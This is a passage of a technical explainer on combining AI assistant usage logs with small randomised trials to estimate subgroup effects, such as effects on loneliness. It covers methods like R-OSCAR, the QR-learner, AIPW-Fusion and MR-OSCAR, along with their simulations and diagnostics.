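# Combining AI assistant logs with a small randomised trial to estimate effects on different groups of users

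## The question and the two sources of data

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers written or spoken requests in conversation. Researchers who want to know how assistants affect their users have two main sources of data. The first is the logs kept by the companies that run assistants, which are observational records of who used the product, when and for what. These logs can cover a very large number of people. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in July 2025. The second source is randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets an assistant, or which version of it. These often enrol a few hundred people. Statisticians have developed methods that combine a large observational source with a small trial, and work from 2025 and 2026 extends them to the common case where the two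 sources record different facts about people. Researchers hope to use these methods to learn how an effect differs between groups of users, which a small trial can seldom show by itself.

Suppose the question is whether using an AI assistant makes people who live alone lonelier. They may have few conversations in a day, so an assistant that replaces a question to a colleague could harm them more than it harms others. It could also provide some company. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, had ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for two weeks and found that their loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations relative to a control group that gave them up for one day. This average doesn't answer the question, because the effect could be large for people who live alone and almost zero for everyone else.

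### Potential outcomes, subgroup effects and confounding

Imagine two loneliness scores for the same person a month from now: Y(1) if the person uses an assistant and Y(−1) if not. (The methods papers code the two conditions as 1 and −1 because it shortens later formulas.) These are the person's potential outcomes, and the difference between them is the effect of the assistant on that person. Nobody can observe both, so researchers estimate averages. The average effect is the mean difference over everyone in the study. A subgroup effect, or conditional average treatment effect (CATE), is the mean difference among people who share certain characteristics, which statisticians call covariates. Asiaee and Pal (2026), in *Improving RCT-Based Treatment Effect Estimation Under Covariate Mismatch via Calibrated Alignment*, define it for the people in the trial:

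$$\tau(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,Y(1) - Y(-1) \mid X = x,\ \text{trial}\,\right]$$

Here E stands for an average, X for the covariates the trial recorded, and x for one set of their values, such as female, aged 34 and living alone. The effect in the running example is the average of τ(x) over all profiles that include living alone.

Comparing users with non-users does not estimate this quantity because of confounding, meaning that some third factor influences both the use of the assistant and the outcome. For example, a person whose partner has just moved out may chat with an assistant more and also feel lonelier, even if the assistant caused none of the loneliness. Confounding is common in AI logs. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) gives the example of students who ask about homework, receive factual answers and use the chatbot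 a lot. The logs then show a correlation between facts and engagement, although more facts might not increase engagement among users who ask about relationships. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that sends harder queries to its larger model, which makes that model look worse than the smaller one.

Analysts can adjust for the confounders they have on record. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) does this by grouping 1,984 people who had chosen to use companion chatbots with non-users who had a similar estimated probability of using one. Such matching makes the groups alike in the recorded covariates, but they may still differ in unrecorded ones, such as a recent break-up.

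Randomisation avoids this problem. If a coin toss decides who gets the assistant, the two groups are alike on average in both recorded and unrecorded characteristics, so the difference between their mean outcomes estimates the average effect. The same holds within any subgroup defined by characteristics people had before the toss. However, randomisation only prevents confounding for what was assigned by chance. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 981 people to text or voice versions of ChatGPT and to types of conversation, but participants chose how long to chat beyond a daily minimum of five minutes. Those who chatted longer ended up lonelier. Because participants chose how long to chat, this finding is open to confounding even though it comes from a trial, much as it would be in logs.

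### Why small trials fail on subgroups

If a trial splits n people equally between two arms and the outcome has a standard deviation of 1, the mean of each arm has variance 1/(n/2), or 2/n. The variance of the difference between the two means is the sum, 4/n, so the standard error of the estimated effect is 2/√n. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, the true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors.

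Comparing the effects in two subgroups is even harder, because the difference includes the errors of both estimates. If a share p of the participants belongs to one subgroup and the rest to the other, the standard error of the difference between the two effects is 2/√(n·p·(1−p)). The table gives this standard error for a trial of 1,000 people.

| Quantity estimated | Standard error | 95% margin | Effect detectable with 80% power |
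|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect, all 1,000 people | 0.063 | ±0.12 | 0.18 |
| Effect among 100 people who live alone | 0.200 | ±0.39 | 0.56 |
| Difference between two subgroups of 500 | 0.126 | ±0.25 | 0.35 |
| Difference between the 100 and the other 900 | 0.211 | ±0.41 | 0.59 |

To estimate the difference between two subgroups as precisely as the average effect, a trial needs four times as many people if the subgroups are equal in size, and eleven times as many if one subgroup is a tenth of the participants. Zhao and colleagues found effects on loneliness of a tenth of a standard deviation. A trial needs about 3,100 people to detect an average effect of that size, and about 35,000 to detect a difference of that size between a tenth of the participants and the rest. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, the standard deviation of loneliness at the start was 0.77 points on a scale from 1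 to 4, so a tenth of a standard deviation is about 0.08 points.

Existing trials are often much smaller than that. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people spent three weeks either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. The researchers also wanted to know whether lonelier people were more susceptible to the chatbot's social effects. The trial had 183 participants and found no overall effect on loneliness, according to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). By the formula above, 183 people give a margin of ±0.29 standard deviations for the average effect and ±0.58 for the difference between a lonelier and a less lonely half, so the null result doesn't rule out most effects of interest.

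The formula somewhat overstates the standard error when the analysis adjusts for baseline information. Zhao and colleagues recruited 625 people to detect an effect of 0.3, yet their estimate of 0.10 reached significance. Its p-value of 0.028 implies a standard error of about 0.045, whereas the formula gives 2/√625 = 0.08. They measured loneliness before and several times during the two weeks, and their model accounted for demographics and stable differences between people. Much of the variation in loneliness comes from such differences, which are unrelated to the treatment, so accounting for them makes the estimate more precise. In general, if baseline information predicts a fraction R² of the variance in the outcome, adjusting for it multiplies the standard error by √(1−R²).

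Logs could help here by giving analysts a better prediction of each participant's outcome, which they would first correct with the trial's own data. But the logs would have to add information beyond the questionnaire that participants fill in on the first day, and that questionnaire can already be a good predictor. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, each additional point of loneliness at the start was associated with an additional 0.88 of a point at the end.

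### What logs and trials record

Chatterji and colleagues list the data that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had in 2025. For each user, OpenAI had the number of messages on each day, the date of first use, the country, the subscription plan and a self-reported age in bands of five to seven years. Language models, with no human reading the text, labelled a sample of messages by topic, by whether they concerned paid work and by whether the user was asking for information, getting something done or expressing a feeling. OpenAI had occupation and education only for a subset of users, and only in aggregated categories. The samples of labelled messages left out minors, deleted conversations, people who had not logged in and people who had opted out of sharing their messages for training, so even a log this large covers only some users. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September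 2026, still relies on self-reported age. The company does not collect gender, so it estimates it from first names.

Other logs are more detailed in some respects. *Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant* (2026) breaks usage down by gender, age group, city level, account tenure, loyalty tier and type of phone. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran 25 automatic classifiers over more than three million conversations to detect signs of loneliness, dependence and the like. They linked the labels to user identifiers.

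None of these lists includes whether a user lives alone. An analyst might guess this from the conversations. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) describes prompts for having a language model predict users' demographics from what they wrote to ChatGPT. Such guesses introduce errors into the analysis, and, as the paper's title suggests, many users would object to them.

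Trials record less about behaviour than logs do, but more about the person. Fang and colleagues asked about age, gender, relationship status, employment, earlier use of chatbots, and tendencies such as emotional avoidance, and measured loneliness with a standard eight-item questionnaire. Trials of AI tutors usually use test scores for the same purpose.

Asiaee and Pal sort the covariates into three blocks: Z for those in both sources, U for those only in the trial and V for those only in the observational data. The blocks for a plausible trial on loneliness would look like this.

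| Block | In the trial | In the logs | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z, shared | yes | yes | age, amount of daily use, date of first use |
| U, trial-only | yes | no | living alone, relationship status, loneliness at the start |
| V, log-only | no | yes | months of conversation topics, classifier labels for emotional content, subscription plan |

Which block a variable belongs to depends on the design of the trial. For example, Zhao and colleagues collected their participants' conversation histories, which moves topics from V to Z. Variables with the same name in both sources may also measure different things. Two weeks after Zhao and colleagues' experiment, participants who had given up AI for the longer period reported spending clearly less time on it than the control group did, but the usage records that 326 participants agreed to share showed no significant difference. The smaller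 number of records may explain part of this discrepancy, but "daily use" measured by a questionnaire is probably not interchangeable with "daily use" recorded by a server.

Asiaee and Pal's method requires an outcome for every person in the observational source. In the running example, a label for lonely-sounding messages is not a loneliness score, so a company would have to survey some of its users before its logs could be of much use.

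Covariate mismatch means that the two sources record different covariates. In covariate shift, they record the same covariates, but the values have different distributions. For example, participants in the trial by Fang and colleagues were 39.9 years old on average, whereas Chatterji and colleagues found that users under 26 sent nearly half of all messages from adults. An analyst can deal with this shift by giving younger participants more weight, provided that the trial has enough of them. Weighting cannot fix a mismatch, because it cannot supply a covariate that was never recorded. If a model predicts loneliness from age and conversation topics, but the trial did not record topics, the analyst has to fill in the missing input or use a model that does not need it.

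### Sharpening the trial's answer or extending it

Researchers combine the two sources for two purposes, and a gap in the data that is harmless for one purpose can be serious for the other.

One aim is to estimate more precisely how the assistant affected the 100 trial participants who live alone. Asiaee and Pal work on this problem. The trial provides the comparison between treatment and control, and the logs are used only to predict outcomes, which reduces noise. The logs do not record who lives alone, but this does not matter here because the trial does. Poor predictions from the logs mainly reduce precision, since randomisation still balances the two arms.

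The other aim is to extend the result to all users. For this, the logs have to describe the population, and a missing variable can change the answer. If the effect depends on whether a user lives alone, and the logs do not show how many users do, these two sources alone are not enough to estimate the average effect across the platform reliably. Imputing the missing variable may not help. Asiaee and Pal cite earlier work in which even ideal linear imputation of an important covariate found in only one source left the bias in place.

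### Whether anyone has done this with assistant logs

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have combined an AI assistant's logs with a randomised trial of user outcomes using a method that handles covariate mismatch. OpenAI had both a large platform study and the trial by Fang and colleagues, but Phang and colleagues analysed the two in parallel without pooling them. The research agenda of Frauen and colleagues covers the training, deployment and evaluation of language models but does not include this combination.

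The closest related work is *The Partial Testimony of Logs* by Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), who study which language model gives the best output when users choose their own model and also judge the result. They combine a large confounded log, a small experiment that assigns models at random, and a simulator that reruns any model on a stored prompt. They prove that the experiment and the simulator together are enough to identify how good each model is, and that the log can only make the estimate more precise.

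A test on news summaries measured regret, the shortfall in quality from picking a model other than the best one. With 2,000 log records and 20 experimental observations, the best method that used the log had a regret of 0.0128, against 0.0170 for the experiment alone. With 200 experimental observations, the experiment alone did slightly better, at 0.0121 against 0.0128.

This may not carry over well to loneliness. Jin and Syrgkanis built both the log and the experiment by resampling one pool of summaries, so the two sources recorded the same features. Their outcome was a quality score from a language model. Their proof also assumes a single exchange between user and model, whereas any effect on loneliness would build up over weeks of conversation. They list pairing real deployment logs with live trials as future work.

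Athey and colleagues use another method, which needs no separate trial. A chatbot's answers are partly random, so each answer is a small experiment if the company also stores an answer the user could have received and the relative probability of the two. This method identifies how a feature of the answers, such as friendliness, affects outcomes like engagement. It cannot show what would happen to a person with no assistant, because every answer in the data, shown or not, comes from an assistant.

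The evidence on how much precision the mismatch methods add therefore comes from other fields. Asiaee and Pal tested their method on simulations, on a childhood-obesity trial linked to electronic health records, and on a partly artificial version of a school experiment in Tennessee.

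## Calibrating predictions from logs to a small trial

The two sources are easiest to combine when they share all their covariates (Z), because the analyst then has none to fill in. Asiaee, Di Gravio and colleagues developed an estimator for this case, R-OSCAR, in *Improving Precision of RCT-Based CATE Estimation using Data Borrowing with Double Calibration* (2023; current version 2026). Asiaee and Pal's method for mismatched covariates builds on the same components.

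### The pseudo-outcome

Let A be 1 for a participant who gets the assistant and −1 for one who does not, and let Y be the outcome. The trial's designers chose the assignment probabilities, so the analyst knows π_A(X), the probability that a person with covariates X would land in the arm they did. The analyst then picks any function m(X) that predicts outcomes from covariates and computes for each participant

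$$\tau_m = \frac{A\,(Y - m(X))}{\pi_A(X)}$$

This number is the pseudo-outcome. In a trial with equal arms, it is the outcome minus the prediction, multiplied by two, with the sign reversed in the control arm. Suppose m predicts a loneliness score of 2.0 for two people. One of them has the assistant and scores 2.3, which gives a pseudo-outcome of 0.6. The other has no assistant and scores 1.9, which gives 0.2.

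A single pseudo-outcome is almost pure noise, but its average among people with covariates x is exactly the subgroup effect. Write μ₁(x) and μ₋₁(x) for the mean outcomes with and without the assistant. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\tau_m \mid X=x] = \pi_1(x)\,\frac{\mu_1(x)-m(x)}{\pi_1(x)} - \pi_{-1}(x)\,\frac{\mu_{-1}(x)-m(x)}{\pi_{-1}(x)}$$

$$= \mu_1(x) - m(x) - \mu_{-1}(x) + m(x) = \tau(x)$$

Because m cancels, a poor prediction cannot bias this average. This holds even if m comes from badly confounded logs, since the proof relies only on random assignment in the trial. It does require the analyst to fit m without the outcomes of the participants whose pseudo-outcomes it is used to compute. Analysts usually do this by cross-fitting, in which they split the trial into parts, fit m on some of them, compute pseudo-outcomes on the rest, and repeat with the parts in different roles.

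A poor prediction does make the pseudo-outcomes noisier. With m = 0, the two people above would have values of 4.6 and −3.8 instead of 0.6 and 0.2.

### The best baseline prediction

The best m is the one that minimises this noise. At a given x, the variance of the pseudo-outcome is the mean of (Y − m)²/π_A² minus τ(x)², and only the first term depends on m. Setting its derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{\mu_1(x)-m(x)}{\pi_1(x)} + \frac{\mu_{-1}(x)-m(x)}{\pi_{-1}(x)} = 0$$

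and therefore

$$m^*(x) = \pi_{-1}(x)\,\mu_1(x) + \pi_1(x)\,\mu_{-1}(x)$$

The best baseline prediction, m*, weights each arm's mean by the probability of assignment to the other arm. If four in five participants get the assistant, m* is 0.2 times the mean with the assistant plus 0.8 times the mean without it. Dividing by π magnifies deviations in the smaller arm, so m should lie close to that arm's mean. Asiaee and colleagues call m* the counterfactual mean outcome because it is the mean outcome people would have if the two assignment probabilities were swapped.

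They also show that if m differs from m* by d(x), the variance of the pseudo-outcome rises by d(x)²/(π₁(x)π₋₁(x)), which is 4d(x)² when the two arms are equally likely.

### The steps of R-OSCAR

Calculating m* requires the mean outcomes in both arms, which a small trial estimates poorly. R-OSCAR first estimates them from the logs, then corrects them.

1. The analyst fits two outcome models to the logs, one for people with the treatment and one for people without it.
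2. In each arm of the trial, the analyst fits a correction to the gap between actual outcomes and the log model's predictions. A penalty keeps the correction simple, because an unrestricted one would just refit the trial and discard the logs.
3. The analyst combines the corrected predictions into m, using the swapped weights, and computes the pseudo-outcomes.
4. The difference between the two corrected predictions serves as a preliminary estimate of the effect. The analyst subtracts it from the pseudo-outcomes, regresses the remainder on the covariates, again with a penalty, and adds the fitted correction.

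With μ̂ᵒ for the log models, δ̂₁ and δ̂₋₁ for the corrections per arm and δ̂ for the final correction, the estimate is

$$\hat\tau(x) = \left[\hat\mu^o(x,1)+\hat\delta_1(x)\right] - \left[\hat\mu^o(x,-1)+\hat\delta_{-1}(x)\right] + \hat\delta(x)$$

The paper's printed algorithm uses the unswapped weights in step 3, although its definition and proof use the swapped ones. The error only reduces precision, and only when the arms are unequal in size.

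The benchmark is RACER, an estimator that uses only the trial data. It fits the outcome models, combines them with the same weights to form m, and regresses the pseudo-outcomes on the covariates.

R-OSCAR should have the better baseline prediction when the gap between logs and trial is simpler than the outcome itself. Asiaee and colleagues show this for linear models with p covariates, of which s have different coefficients in the two sources. Up to constants and a factor of log p, the squared error of the predictions in one arm is p/n using only a trial with n people in that arm, and p/N + s/n when logs from N people are added. For 100 covariates, two differing coefficients, 125 trial participants and 5,000 log users per arm, these formulas give 0.80 for the trial alone and 0.036 with the logs. The size of the gap doesn't enter the formula. If log users are a full point lonelier than trial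 participants with the same covariates, a single constant corrects the difference. If every covariate relates to loneliness differently in the logs, s is as large as p and the analyst gains nothing from using the logs.

### How much precision there is to gain

In a trial with equal arms and an outcome with variance 1, if the treatment has the same effect on all n people in a subgroup, the variance of their pseudo-outcome is four times the residual variance. The residual variance is the variation that covariates cannot explain plus the average squared error of m. The standard error of the subgroup effect is therefore 2√(residual variance/n). The table applies this formula to a subgroup of 100 people, with residual variances chosen for illustration.

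| Baseline prediction | Residual variance | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.200 | ±0.39 |
| From the trial only | 0.60 | 0.155 | ±0.30 |
| With logs | 0.55 | 0.148 | ±0.29 |
| Best possible | 0.50 | 0.141 | ±0.28 |

In this example, using the logs halves the error in the baseline prediction, from 0.10 to 0.05, but reduces the standard error by only 4%. That reduction is equivalent to adding about nine participants to the subgroup, while a perfect prediction would be equivalent to adding 20. Most of the improvement over the unadjusted estimate comes from covariates the trial already had.

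Jung and Yang (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Data Fusion for Treatment Effect Estimation*, derive exact limits for the average effect. Their estimator, AIPW-Fusion, uses the logs in two ways:

$$\hat\theta = \text{mean}_{\text{trial}}\left(Z^{\lambda}\right) + \omega\left[\text{mean}_{\text{logs}}\left(r\,\hat g\right) - \text{mean}_{\text{trial}}\left(\hat g\right)\right]$$

The pseudo-outcome Z^λ uses an outcome regression that blends the trial's own, with weight 1 − λ, and the one from the logs, with weight λ. The second term uses ĝ, the effect predicted from the logs for each person, and r, which reweights log users to resemble trial participants. If r is correct, the expression in brackets is zero on average, but in any one trial it measures whether the participants happen to have unusually large or small predicted effects. The weight ω determines how much the estimate adjusts for this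 chance imbalance.

Each part can remove a different piece of the variance. The second term can remove at most the variance of the subgroup effects. If these effects have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the residual variance is 0.60, that is 0.04 out of 2.44, or less than 2%. In the designs that Jung and Yang simulated, this share was between 2% and 10%.

The blend does not help if the trial's own regression is already right. In that case, the residuals average zero for every combination of covariates and arm. The difference between the two regressions' predictions depends only on covariates and arm, so it cannot correlate with those residuals or cancel any of them. The logs can therefore only correct errors in the trial's regression. These errors may be large when a model with many covariates is fitted to data from 300 people, but they shrink as the trial grows.

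### Whether confounding can still reach the estimate

According to Asiaee and colleagues, severe bias in the observational data reduces efficiency but does not bias the result. The proof above establishes this for the pseudo-outcomes, but R-OSCAR's reported estimate starts from the difference between two log-based predictions and can move away from it only as far as the penalised corrections allow.

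The usual penalty is the lasso, which charges for the sum of the absolute coefficients. For a single standardised covariate, the lasso takes the correction the data call for and moves it towards zero by a fixed threshold t:

$$\hat\delta = \text{sign}(z)\,\max(|z| - t,\ 0)$$

Suppose the preliminary estimate in step 4 is that the assistant raises loneliness by 0.40 standard deviations more among people under 26 than among older people, mostly because of confounding in the logs. The true difference is 0.10, and for simplicity the pseudo-outcomes average exactly that. The needed correction z is −0.30, but a threshold of 0.25 shrinks it to −0.05, so the R-OSCAR estimate is 0.35. Five sixths of the confounding remains, even though every pseudo-outcome was unbiased.

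The bias that shrinkage leaves uncorrected mainly affects differences between subgroups, because analysts usually leave the constant term unpenalised, which corrects the average effect in full. A threshold of 0.25 is not extreme. Analysts typically choose the threshold by cross-validation, and when the standard error is around 0.15, it has to be large to keep the correction from being mostly noise.

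The paper's reply is that the estimate is consistent. As the trial grows, it converges to the true subgroup effects even if the log models and the per-arm corrections are wrong, provided that the final correction has the right form. In the example, a suitable threshold shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size. With 25 times as many participants, the threshold would be 0.05 and the estimate would be 0.15. Naive pooling of log and trial data lacks this protection. However, the result concerns large trials, and people borrow from logs because their trial is small.

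The trial-only estimator has a similar problem because its penalty pulls differences between subgroups towards zero. With the same threshold, it would estimate no difference, an error of 0.10. If the difference predicted from the logs had been 0.15 instead of 0.40, R-OSCAR would have estimated 0.15, which is closer. So which estimator is more accurate in a small trial depends on whether the log prediction or zero is closer to the true difference.

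Analysts can avoid relying on the log-based difference by regressing the pseudo-outcomes directly on the covariates and using the logs only in m. Asiaee and colleagues mention this option but prefer their own. Karlsson, De Bartolomeis and colleagues (2025) use it in the QR-learner, which they present in *Robust Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Randomized Trials Leveraging External Data*. Its pseudo-outcome adds the difference between two predictions to a weighted residual, which is algebraically equal to A(Y − m)/π with the swapped weights. The outcome models use both the logs and the trial, but the final regression uses only trial data. A penalty in that regression would pull the estimate towards a simpler pattern of effects rather than towards the pattern in the logs.

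Karlsson and colleagues prove that, if the assignment probabilities are known and the class of candidate functions contains the true subgroup effects, those effects are the unique best fit to these pseudo-outcomes for any fixed outcome models. Better outcome models still help in a finite sample. When an analyst compares two candidate effect functions by how well they fit the pseudo-outcomes, noise that averages zero can make the worse candidate look better. The variance of this noise has an upper bound that rises with the weighted squared error of the outcome models, so the QR-learner fits those models to minimise that error. Using external data for this requires assuming that people with the same covariates have the same potential outcomes in both sources and that the external data are unconfounded. If the assumption fails, the external data may not improve the estimates, but the QR-learner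 still targets the true subgroup effects. As a further safeguard, Karlsson and colleagues combine the QR-learner with a trial-only learner and prove that the combination is, in large samples, no worse than either.

Jung and Yang extend their approach to subgroup effects with two learners. DR-Fusion regresses pseudo-outcomes on covariates. R-Fusion uses a different weighting, which matches DR-Fusion's when the arms are equal. Both add a term that compares the fitted effects with ĝ in the logs and subtracts the same comparison in the trial. Confounding can change the target if r is wrong, but if r is right, the two comparisons cancel on average and the target stays the same.

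An analyst picks λ and ω by validation on held-out data, and the theory guarantees that the choice is almost as good as using the trial alone. This guarantee is weak for small trials. With 300 participants, a third of them held out, nine candidate pairs of weights and 95% confidence, it allows an excess mean squared error of about 3.2B², where B bounds the size of pseudo-outcomes and effects. The largest possible error is 4B². Evidence for using these learners in small trials therefore has to come from simulations.

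### Simulations and a class-size experiment

Asiaee and colleagues simulated trials of 250 to 1,000 people and observational data on 10,000, with 100 covariates. Ten covariates affected the outcome in each arm, and two coefficients per arm differed between the trial and the observational data. The table shows the root mean squared error of the estimated subgroup effects, averaged over 100 repetitions.

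| Trial participants | Trial only (RACER) | With logs (R-OSCAR) |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| 500 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

R-OSCAR with 250 participants came close to RACER with 1,000, which is the basis for the claim that logs can cut the required trial by up to 75%. This is far more than the 8% implied by the example with 100 people (0.55/0.60), and the difference is mostly due to noise. If the covariates have unit variance, they would explain about 96% of the variation in outcomes under the simulation's settings. Almost all the error would then come from not knowing the outcome models, which logs can fix. The precision that Zhao and colleagues reported for their loneliness trial implies that about a third of the variance remained after adjustment. A log-based model of the same covariates cannot remove whatever part of that is true noise. The simulated gap between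 the logs and the trial was also sparse and linear, as the method assumes.

R-OSCAR's advantage was smaller when the linear models were wrong. With 1,000 participants, its error was 1.50 against 1.54 for RACER when the true model had quadratic terms, and 0.28 against 0.32 with sine terms. Every method became less accurate when covariates that modify the effect were removed from both data sources, and removing just one sharply reduced the accuracy of the methods that rely on a baseline prediction. R-OSCAR remained the most accurate, but by a shrinking margin.

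Another simulation, with 250 trial participants, added an unrecorded confounder to the logs and increased its influence on the outcome, κ, from 0 to 4. The median error of R-OSCAR rose from 0.204 to 0.300, while RACER's stayed at 0.330. Borrowing from the logs was therefore not harmful here, even under strong confounding. But this was a mild test for subgroup effects, because the confounder had the same influence on outcomes in both arms, and the formulas imply that it shifted the log-based effect by roughly 0.8 to 1 times κ for everyone. A single constant can correct most of that shift. Confounding that is strong among young users and absent among older ones would be harder to correct, and assistant logs could well contain it.

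Jung and Yang used one synthetic design with more demanding confounding, which was strongest for people likely to be treated, and added two benchmarks with real covariates and simulated outcomes. Trials had 300 to 3,000 participants, and the observational data had 15,000. In all 45 settings, the mean squared error of DR-Fusion and R-Fusion was 53% to 67% of a trial-only learner's. In small trials, most of the reduction in error came from the way the method borrows from the observational data. With 3,000 participants, nearly all of it came from making ĝ available as an extra covariate in the final regression. A trial-only analysis of the same form could also use ĝ once somebody has computed it from the logs.

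For the average effect, AIPW-Fusion's measured advantage depends on which trial-only estimator it is compared with. AIPW-Fusion sets aside a third of the trial to tune its weights, and the main comparison imposes the same split on the trial-only estimator, although a practitioner without logs would have no reason to use it. Against a trial-only estimator that fits its regressions on two thirds of the data, the ratio of AIPW-Fusion's error to the trial-only error with 300 participants rises from 0.55–0.60 to 0.70–0.76 in the synthetic design and from 0.46–0.48 to 0.63–0.65 in the first benchmark. In the second benchmark it falls slightly. With 3,000 participants, the ratios are between 0.90 and 1.01. AIPW-Fusion's 95% intervals were 63% to 99% as wide as those of the trial-only estimator with the matching split, and they covered the true value 94% to 96% of the time.

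The test closest to real data uses the Tennessee STAR experiment, in which researchers randomly assigned pupils to small or regular classes. Asiaee and colleagues took 4,218 pupils with complete first-grade records and drew small trials containing 10% to 50% of the pupils in rural and inner-city schools. They built a confounded observational sample from the remaining pupils by keeping everyone in regular classes but only the lower-scoring half of those in small classes, which makes small classes look worse than they are. R-OSCAR was clearly more accurate than RACER at every trial size, measured against effects estimated from the full experiment. Karlsson and colleagues also report lower error and more power to detect differences between pupils in the STAR data.

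These results show that the methods can work even when selection on the outcome is strong. But both data sources came from one experiment, so they used the same tests and covariate definitions. A company that combined a survey of its assistant's users with an outside trial would not have that advantage.

### Checking whether the logs help

Nobody can verify directly that the gap between logs and trial is simple. Asiaee and colleagues therefore propose a diagnostic that checks a consequence of it, namely that corrected log models predict the outcomes of held-out trial participants better than trial-only models do. The analyst divides the trial into five parts, fits both kinds of model on four of them, and computes for each person in the fifth

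$$D_i = \left(Y_i - \text{trial-only prediction}\right)^2 - \left(Y_i - \text{corrected log prediction}\right)^2$$

After rotating through all five parts, the analyst averages these differences, using weights that reflect how much each arm contributes to the variance of the pseudo-outcomes. The analyst then resamples participants to get a one-sided lower confidence limit for the average. If the limit is above zero, R-OSCAR becomes the main analysis. Otherwise the analyst reports RACER and keeps R-OSCAR as a sensitivity check.

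In simulations with 300 trial participants and 10,000 log users, the diagnostic favoured R-OSCAR 97% of the time when at most 5% of coefficients differed between the sources, and 40% of the time when at least half did. In the test with the unrecorded confounder, it favoured R-OSCAR less often as confounding grew, falling from 100% to 19% of the time. That was somewhat too seldom, since R-OSCAR was still the better estimator at the strongest confounding.

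The diagnostic is poor at detecting the shrinkage leak, because it measures how well the models predict outcomes, not how well they predict effects. If the corrected predictions for young users are 0.15 too high with the assistant and 0.15 too low without it, the estimated effect is 0.30 too high, but the squared prediction error rises by only 0.0225, against a residual variance of about 0.5. If the logs reduce the squared error by 0.05 in other respects, the diagnostic will still tend to favour borrowing.

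The diagnostic has also had one test on separately collected records. Greenlight Plus is a trial of a digital programme to prevent childhood obesity, and the analysis covers 467 children at six sites. Three of the sites supplied health records on 8,867 other children. Because the programme existed only in the trial, these are single-arm records, so Asiaee and colleagues borrowed the outcome model for the control arm and took the other from the trial. (Assistant logs would have the reverse gap, as they contain users only.)

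The researchers treated each site as a small trial. Borrowing reduced the prediction error in the control arm by 28% at the University of North Carolina (34 participants), 17% at Duke (55 participants) and 5% at Vanderbilt (241 participants). Only the North Carolina reduction had a 95% interval that excluded zero. The three sites without records showed no reliable improvement. At a one-sided 5% level, the diagnostic supported borrowing at North Carolina and Duke but at none of the sites without records. The gain at North Carolina disappeared when the researchers shuffled the outcomes in the health records, so it had come from the relation between covariates and outcomes rather than from the number of records.

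Better predictions in the control arm did not narrow the intervals for the effects. In the pooled data, the intervals for individual children had the same average width with and without the health records, 1.51 points on a standardised weight-for-length scale, and all of them included zero. The researchers calculated the intervals from an ordinary regression on the trial, so the widths do not reflect the accuracy of the model built from the records. A better calculation might show some gain. But the treated arm, which the records do not cover, contributed half of the variance, so perfect knowledge of the control arm would have narrowed the intervals by at most 29%.

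## Imputing covariates the trial did not record: a childhood-obesity trial

To use R-OSCAR, an analyst must compute the log model's prediction for every trial participant. This is impossible if the model needs covariates that only the logs record (V). *Improving RCT-Based CATE Estimation Under Covariate Mismatch via Double Calibration* (Pal, Huling and Asiaee, 2026) proposes two solutions. SR-OSCAR drops V and learns the outcome models from the shared covariates (Z) alone. MR-OSCAR, the paper's main proposal, predicts V for each participant from Z and uses the prediction in place of the missing value. Pal and colleagues tried both on Greenlight Plus, the childhood-obesity trial that Asiaee and colleagues used to test their diagnostic.

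### The steps of MR-OSCAR

1. In the logs, the analyst fits a model g that predicts V from Z.
2. The analyst applies this model to the trial participants, which gives each of them an imputed value V̂ = g(Z).
3. In the logs, the analyst fits an outcome model for each condition, using Z and the actual V.
4. In each arm of the trial, the analyst computes this model's predictions from Z and V̂, then fits a penalised correction to the gap between the predictions and the actual outcomes. The correction can use Z, V̂ and the trial-only covariates (U).
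5. The rest follows R-OSCAR, and the final regression uses only U and Z.

In the linear version, every regression is a lasso whose penalty is chosen separately by cross-validation. SR-OSCAR skips the first two steps and leaves V out of the remaining steps.

MR-OSCAR estimates effects by U and Z only. In the running example, it could estimate the effect among 34-year-olds who live alone, averaged over the topics they discuss with the assistant, but not how the effect varies by topic.

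The method assumes that people with the same Z have the same distribution of V in both sources, and that within the trial, U does not help predict V once Z is known. Both assumptions are doubtful for assistants. Trial participants may talk about different things from other users of the same age who chat equally often. People who live alone may also have more emotional conversations than people of the same age who live with a partner, in which case U does help predict V. Checking either assumption requires recording V for some trial participants.

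If the assumption fails, V̂ predicts V less accurately, but it is still a function of Z, so it cannot bias the pseudo-outcomes. A poor V̂ can still distort the final estimate through the penalised corrections, as in R-OSCAR.

### The error bound

Pal and colleagues derive an upper bound on the average squared error of the estimated subgroup effects. When all models are linear and have few non-zero coefficients, the bound is, up to constants,

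$$\Delta^2 + L^2 r_{\text{im}}^2 + \frac{s_\tau \log p_r}{n} + \frac{s_\delta \log p}{n} + \frac{s_\mu \log p_o}{N} + \frac{s_g \log p_z}{N}$$

Here n is the number of trial participants and N is the number of log users. Of the p covariates in total, the trial records p_r, the logs record p_o, and both record p_z. Each s is the number of non-zero coefficients in one of the models.

| Term | Source of error | What reduces it |
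|---|---|---|
| Δ² | The true effects do not have the form of the final regression, for example because they are not linear | A more flexible final regression |
| L²r²_im | The analyst uses V̂ instead of V; r²_im is the average squared imputation error, and L is the most that the outcome can change per unit of V | Shared covariates that predict V better |
| s_τ log p_r / n | Learning how the effect varies | More trial participants |
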